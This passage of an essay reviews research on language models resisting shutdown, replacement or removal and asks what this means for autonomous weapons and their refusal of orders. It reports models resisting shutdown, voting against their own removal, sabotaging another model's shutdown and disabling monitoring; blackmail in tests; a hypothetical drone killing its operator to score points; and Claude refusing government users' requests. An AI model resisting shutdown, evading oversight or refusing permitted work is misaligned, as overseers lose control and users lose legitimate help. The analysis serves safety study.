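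Rehm used a different law to test the effect of delay. When the removal was immediate, voters approved it on 9.3 per cent of ballots if the preview named the agent, and on 15.0 per cent if it said only that one agent would be removed. When the removal was set for a later round and the preview named nobody, approval rose to 55 per cent. Two thirds of voters mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, so most had understood the law. Naming the agent to be removed later lowered approval by 5.5 points if it was another agent and by 38.6 points if it was the voter.

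That difference is the strongest evidence in any of these studies that models treat their own removal differently from another's, because nothing else in the law had changed. But the voters protected only the name that their instructions had given them. The same model played all five agents, so when a community removed one, the model carried on playing the other four. Rehm's results also come from one kind of game with small groups, and each ballot experiment used only one law.

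### A survival drive, unfinished work, imitation or wording

A system with a drive to survive should resist its own end more than anyone else's, whether or not it has work left to do. Rehm's named voters fit this prediction, and the systems that resisted replacement fit it more loosely. But a sentence about duty shouldn't eliminate a strong drive in nine cases out of ten. Such a drive also wouldn't explain why models protect each other. Rehm cites a 2026 study by Potter and colleagues in which models sabotaged another model's shutdown even though they had nothing at stake themselves.

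Models may instead resist because stopping would leave a task unfinished, as the theory about goals and survival predicts. Biyani and colleagues provide the best test. In one of their six orders, they told the model that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use its changes. Models resisted this order least in all three collections. On the developers' sessions, they ignored it 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.7 per cent for a plain request to stop. A drive to survive doesn't obviously explain that difference, but a drive to finish the task could, because cancelling the task leaves nothing to finish.

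The models' own explanations are consistent with this, though they may not reveal the real cause. In between 12 and 26 per cent of the refusals, depending on the collection, the model put the task first, and in others it questioned whether the order was genuine. When Kimi was ordered to stop because its budget was nearly used up, it wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out". Results from Apollo Research, another testing group, are also consistent with this. According to Chin, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its monitoring in about 5 per cent of tests when it had a strongly worded goal, and in under 1 per cent without one.

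Unfinished work doesn't fully explain these results, because in Migliarini's upgrade scenarios the model only had to give advice, yet its advice still depended on its role. Imitation of human writing may explain that better. People write a great deal about fearing death and defending their jobs, and about computers that turn on their makers. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

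Training a model on different text can also change what it writes about being shut down. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) describes an experiment by Chua and colleagues, who trained models on text in which an AI claims to be conscious. The models then expressed sadness about being shut down, which the training text had never mentioned. They seem to have taken on a familiar character, including traits the text left out. Masumori and Ikegami may have encouraged something similar, since their instructions mentioned dying and killing and they asked each model to describe its "thoughts and feelings".

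The wording of the instructions had large effects in nearly every study.

| Change in the instructions | What the model did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 told to allow shutdown (Chin) | Interfered with the shutdown | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-4o told it was in a game (Masumori and Ikegami) | Attacked | 83% | 17% |
| A Qwen3 model told to accept replacement (Migliarini and colleagues) | Favoured itself in both roles | 77% | 32% |
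| Note on self-interest swapped for one on duty (Rehm) | Rejected its own removal | 97.5% | 9% |

The effect of wording limits all the other explanations more than it competes with them. A model that responds to appeals to duty might still have a drive to survive, since people respond to such appeals too. But any statement of how strongly a model resists its own end must include the instructions it was given.

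Unfinished work seems to best explain the shutdown results, and imitation seems to best explain the blackmail. The fishery votes are harder to explain because a model that protects its own name would vote the same way whether it was imitating a person or had acquired a preference of its own. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, examined the internal signals of a very small model as it chose whether to keep a process running. Adjusting those signals changed only four answers from "keep" to "stop", all about the model's own shutdown rather than another program's. Four answers are too few to support a conclusion, and Davaripour warns that even a clear preference for "keep" wouldn't demonstrate a motive.

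### What could carry over to a weapon

These results don't apply to a seeker that compares radar pulses with a library of known signals, because it wasn't trained on stories about death and doesn't take instructions in words. They would matter if an army let a language model, or something trained in a similar way, decide when a loitering munition should attack.

For such a weapon, the shutdown studies are a warning about the abort order rather than the dive, since the dive would complete its task. An operator who called off the attack would be in the same position as the people who told Kimi to stop before it had applied its fix. The cancelled tasks suggest an easy precaution: word the order so that it withdraws the target as well as stopping the attack. Testers would need to find out whether this helps with weapons, since Biyani and colleagues tried it only on computer work.

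The operator would also need a way to prove who was giving the order. Without one, the designers would have to choose between a weapon that sometimes ignores its operator and one that an enemy can stop by sending a message. The same choice appeared in the tests with false orders.

The fishery votes and the poisoned path are closer to the weapon's dive. They are a reason to test the weapon with the exact words it will receive in use, because "one munition will be expended" and "you will be destroyed" might produce different decisions about the same attack. Testers could swap the two phrases in thousands of simulated attacks and compare the results. They shouldn't assume the weapon's rate will match the rates in these studies, though, because even two models from the same company differed. GPT-4o entered the poison in two trials out of six and GPT-4.1 in all of them.

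## Whether a weapon should be able to refuse an order

A weapon might disobey an order to attack as well as an order to stop. People disagree about whether that would be a defect or an improvement, partly because "refuse" can refer to three different events.

A munition may break off an attack because a programmed condition fails, such as when it leaves its area or loses the signal it was following. Almost everyone wants this, and the Pentagon's directive requires a version of it.

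A weapon might also refuse to carry out an attack because it would be unlawful. Critics of autonomous weapons complain that machines can't do this, whereas a soldier can refuse to shoot prisoners and in many armies must. Arkin designed his ethical governor to make this possible. Commanders have more reason to be wary, because a weapon that judges whether an attack is lawful may judge wrongly while their own troops are under fire.

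Few people, if any, seem to want a weapon to refuse an order because obeying would destroy it. The owners of a recoverable munition may want it back, but they can include that as a condition in its program.

Stopping an attack because a required condition has not been met is close to refusing it because it is unlawful. A munition programmed to avoid a hospital's coordinates, for example, helps prevent unlawful attacks without judging whether any attack is lawful.

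### The dilemma over illegal orders

The critics' complaint has an obvious appeal. A dictator who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that some of them won't, and machines would remove that worry. But governments have also promised that people will stay in control. The Pentagon's directive, which Wood (2023) summarises in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The UN expert group now speaks of "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*. A weapon that could refuse its commander seems to break that promise, which leads to a dilemma:

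1. If a weapon can't refuse, it will carry out an illegal order.
2. If it can refuse, its commander doesn't fully control it.
3. So every autonomous weapon is objectionable, whichever way its designers build it.

People who want to ban the weapons can accept this conclusion, but those who want to improve them have to dispute a premise, and the weak point is the phrase "fully control". Officers don't fully control soldiers in this sense either, because soldiers may refuse illegal orders, yet nobody concludes that armies are out of control. The comparison is imperfect because an officer can question a soldier who refused, and a court can punish one who refused without good reason. With a machine, the army can only examine a log and change the software.

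Who can start an attack also matters more than who can prevent one. If a weapon can refuse to attack but can't attack without an order, a strike happens only when a commander orders it and the weapon doesn't refuse. This adds a safeguard without letting the weapon kill anyone a person hasn't chosen to attack.

The safeguard has a price, though. Suppose that commanders give 1,000 orders to attack and that 20 of them are unlawful. The weapon declines 80 per cent of the unlawful attacks and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the lawful ones. It then declines

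0.8 × 20 = 16 unlawful attacks and 0.05 × 980 = 49 lawful ones,

so three quarters of its refusals are mistakes. Some of those 49 may leave troops without support. Commanders who notice the pattern will want an override, and will probably get into the habit of using it, including on some of the 16.

A refusal that an officer can override would still be useful. A weapon that stops and requires confirmation gives a tired officer a second look at the target, and records who confirmed the attack and when. But an officer who means to commit a crime will confirm it. To stop that officer, the weapon would have to keep refusing after a person with full authority had insisted, which is hard to reconcile with governments' promises of human control. So a weapon that remains under human control can help prevent unlawful attacks made in error, but probably not intentional ones.

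### A drone with no link to its operator

Confirmation also requires a working radio link. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack a mortar in the yard of a house. The enemy jams the link on the way, and when the drone arrives, its camera picks up women and children beside the mortar. Attacking would carry out an order the commander gave without knowing they were there, but breaking off would seem to overrule the commander.

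One reply is that the commander can decide beforehand. She might instruct the drone to break off if it detects any civilians within 50 metres, and breaking off is then her decision, which the drone carries out. Hepworth and colleagues give this reply some support. They think "meaningful human control", a phrase common in this debate, suggests micromanagement, and they would replace it with "meaningful human command". A commander can command a drone without steering it, much as leaders in many Western armies already practise mission command, in which they state what they intend and how much risk they accept, then trust subordinates to decide on the spot.

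The reply works well for a plain limit. The commander knows the limit, could have chosen another, and can foresee what the drone will do if its camera detects a child. This is much simpler than mission command, which relies on subordinates who share the commander's understanding of the problem. Hepworth and colleagues ask whether machines can meet several of mission command's principles, and answer "Yes and No". A drone with a 50-metre limit doesn't need to understand anything, because the limit works like a standing order.

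It works less well if the drone can't reliably detect what the limit refers to. Suppose the commander tolerates up to two civilians, there are four in the yard, and the camera detects each with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others. The drone breaks off only if it detects at least three, which happens with a probability of

4(0.7)³(0.3) + (0.7)⁴ ≈ 0.65.

In the other 35 per cent of cases the drone attacks, although the commander's limit forbids it. She chose the limit, but she accepted the 35 per cent risk only if somebody had measured the camera's performance and told her. If she had known, she could have ordered the drone to break off if it detected anyone at all, which would have cut the chance of an attack to under 1 per cent. The true figures could be worse, because a wall that hides one person may well hide all four.

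The wording of the limit also matters. If it mentions only women and children, the drone would treat every man in the yard as a fighter, although the law protects male civilians equally. And if the commander writes "break off if the harm would be excessive", she leaves the hardest judgement to the drone. The result would then hardly be her decision, though she would still be responsible for sending the drone.

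Even a clear and well-tested limit can lead to a bad outcome. The mortar might be shelling a clinic with sixty patients, so that more people would die if the drone left it alone than if it destroyed it. A soldier who knew why the commander had set the limit might see this and radio for advice, or make an exception, but the drone would fly away. The commander is responsible for the outcome because she accepted that her limit would sometimes be wrong, but nobody decided that these patients should be the ones harmed. Such cases would be a weak reason to remove the limit, since without it the drone would also attack in all the ordinary cases where the people in the yard are the only ones at risk.

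### Arkin's case for a machine that needn't protect itself

Arkin argued that a robot can hold fire while a possible target's identity is uncertain, because it doesn't need to protect itself. A commander could also expend it where sending a soldier would be hard to justify, which Arkin loosely called self-sacrificing use.

Imagine a checkpoint where a car fails to slow down. Perhaps one such car in fifty carries a bomb, and the other forty-nine have confused drivers or bad brakes. A soldier who waits to find out may die, so it is understandable if he fires early. A robot can let the car come right up to it. If the robot costs $200,000, waiting costs its owners

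$200,000 / 50 = $4,000

per car on average, which is a very low price for not shooting forty-nine innocent drivers. The argument assumes that no soldiers stand near the robot. If a platoon is sheltering behind it, waiting puts them in danger, and the robot's indifference to its own fate doesn't help.

The argument also assumes that the owners are willing to lose the robot. If it costs $20 million, waiting costs $400,000 per car, and somebody will propose that it shoot sooner. Owners are therefore likely to make expensive machines protect themselves. Arkin's partial answer is that a machine can do this in ways that endanger nobody. For example, an aircraft can turn away from a suspected missile launcher without bombing it. Designers could let the machine's price affect where it goes, but never how much evidence it needs before it fires. However, the robot at the checkpoint can't move away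 without abandoning its post.

Another objection is that an army that risks only machines may use force more often. Suppose that robots halve the civilian deaths per strike, from two to one, but that a government that no longer fears losing soldiers orders 300 strikes instead of 100. Civilian deaths then rise from 200 to 300. Trials can measure deaths per strike but not how often governments will order strikes, so Arkin's comparison between robots and soldiers could be right about each attack even if using robots increased the deaths in a whole war.

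Some philosophers think that removing risk undermines the right to fight. Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, describe Paul Kahn's "paradox of riskless warfare". If soldiers may kill because they are defending themselves against people who threaten them, then soldiers nobody can threaten lose that justification, yet every army tries to make its soldiers that safe. Rebera and Wood see good reasons to reject Kahn's strong claims. They also point out that the worry is old. A church council in 1139 condemned the "murderous art of crossbowmen and archers", and ideas of military honour later adapted to rifles, artillery and aircraft.

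Rebera and Wood mainly discuss whether soldiers who fight without risk still need the traditional martial virtues. Robert Sparrow argued that remote drone pilots don't need courage, because they have nothing to fear, and have little chance to show mercy, because they see their targets as pixels and often decide as a team. Others concluded that such pilots need clear rules more than good character, and that people who are safe and calm should meet a higher standard because they can think harder about a decision. Arkin's robot is the extreme case, since it is never afraid and has only rules.

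Rebera and Wood reply that the change is less severe than this, and cite the conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine, many of whom work close enough to the front to be in constant danger. They also stress that rules have exceptions and need interpreting, which takes practical wisdom, the ability to notice what matters in a situation and weigh it well. The drone over the clinic's attackers lacked that ability. If they are right, an army that buys robots still needs judgement, and much of it has to come from whoever writes the robots' limits.

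Mercy doesn't fit well into any of the three kinds of refusal. Rebera and Wood describe it as refraining, out of compassion, from harm that would be justified. A soldier who sees a lone enemy washing his shirt in a stream and doesn't shoot has declined a lawful attack without gaining anything himself. A weapon built to decline only unlawful attacks would shoot. Its designers could add a rule against firing on soldiers who are washing, but that would be the army's leniency, fixed in advance for everybody, and enemy soldiers could exploit it by pretending to wash.

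### The drone that attacked its own operator

In June 2023, newspapers around the world reported that an American military drone had "killed" its operator in a simulation. Their source was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI test and operations. In his account, the drone scored points for destroying enemy radars and missiles, but a human operator could forbid an attack. The drone therefore killed the operator, and when its trainers taught it not to, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

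This never happened, even in a simulation. The Air Force denied running any such test, and Hamilton said he had been describing a thought experiment. According to Wood, Hamilton added that the Air Force wouldn't need to run it "to realize that this is a plausible outcome". The story can still illustrate how a badly chosen goal could lead a drone to behave this way, and that can be checked with arithmetic.

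Suppose the drone finds ten radars, each worth one point, and the operator forbids attacks on four of them. The table shows the drone's score under three ways of awarding points. In each case, the drone removes the operator or the tower before asking for any approval.

| What the drone does | Any radar counts | Any radar counts, minus 20 for killing the operator | Only approved radars count |
|---|---|---|---|
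| Obeys the operator | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Kills the operator | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Destroys the tower | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The penalty blocks only one of the two ways the drone could get round the operator. Counting only the radars that the operator approved works better, because the drone then can't score without the operator. But the drone could then gain by getting more approvals, perhaps by sending pictures that leave out the house next to the radar.

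Hamilton's drone doesn't need a wish to survive, and the only orders it refuses are orders to stop. A designer could prevent that kind of refusal and still let the drone break off an unlawful strike. To behave as in the story, the drone would also need information about where the operator is, that the vetoes come from the operator, and that a dead operator can't send orders. Harpy has none of this information, though a far more capable system might.

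Wood uses the story to defend testing. Such a drone would fail the review that the Pentagon's directive requires, and tests exist to find such faults. If every alarming result brought demands to cancel the project, he argues, developers would learn to hide their results. That seems right, as long as the tests could reveal the fault.

Wood is less convincing when he connects the drone with "disciplined initiative", a benchmark that two writers at the US Army War College proposed for autonomous weapons. It includes justified disobedience, in which a soldier departs from an order to achieve a greater aim. Wood grants that a drone which attacks its operator has clearly failed, but he sees its behaviour as a step towards this ability. However, a soldier with disciplined initiative departs from the wording of an order to achieve what the commander wants, while Hamilton's drone follows its scoring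 rule literally, against everyone's wishes. Making the drone better at this would only make it more dangerous.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the question of refusal came before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, a dispute over Claude, Anthropic's language model. The judge listed the facts, most of which both sides accept. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

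Anthropic's reason for the limit on weapons was reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company he heads supports using AI for defence, and that the department already relied on Claude for work such as intelligence analysis. A repost, *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, includes his view that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's best AI systems aren't reliable enough to power them. So Anthropic was not asking for a weapon that could refuse orders on moral grounds. If Amodei is right about reliability, there is also reason to doubt that Claude could be trusted to decide which attacks to decline.

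The department objected to a supplier having any say. Defence secretary Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Three days later President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. In early March the department formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions.

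Anthropic won the first case on 27 August. The California judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also found that the limits on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them through the software and couldn't directly see how the department was using the model. On those facts, the department would have breached the contract by using Claude to run an autonomous weapon, but the contract wouldn't have made Claude refuse.

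A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic in the second case on 25 September, by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority thought the department was reasonably unsure whether Claude would perform "as needed and intended", because the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and because the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation already under way. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court accepted that it was reasonable to fear people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and didn't require Anthropic to have had a bad motive.

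The known refusals were much less serious than a weapon failing to fire. In one case, a commercial version of Claude turned down some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Such refusals are false alarms by a safety filter. They partly support the department's worry, because a filter that wrongly flags a health researcher's request as a threat might do the same with a soldier's. But they don't show that Claude would refuse a lawful strike, and the government conceded in California that the technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

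The case also complicates the reply that a limit set in advance is the commander's decision. A commander who tells a drone to avoid civilians has set that limit herself, but a restriction that a company trained into the software before selling it becomes hers only if she knows about it and accepts it. An army could reasonably insist on being told about every such restriction and on testing what triggers it. Whether it should insist on having none is less clear, since a weapon that carries out every order would also carry out illegal ones.

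Both rulings stand because they concern different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that an injunction still blocks the broader designation, but the department may exclude Anthropic's products from its own contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, and Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.
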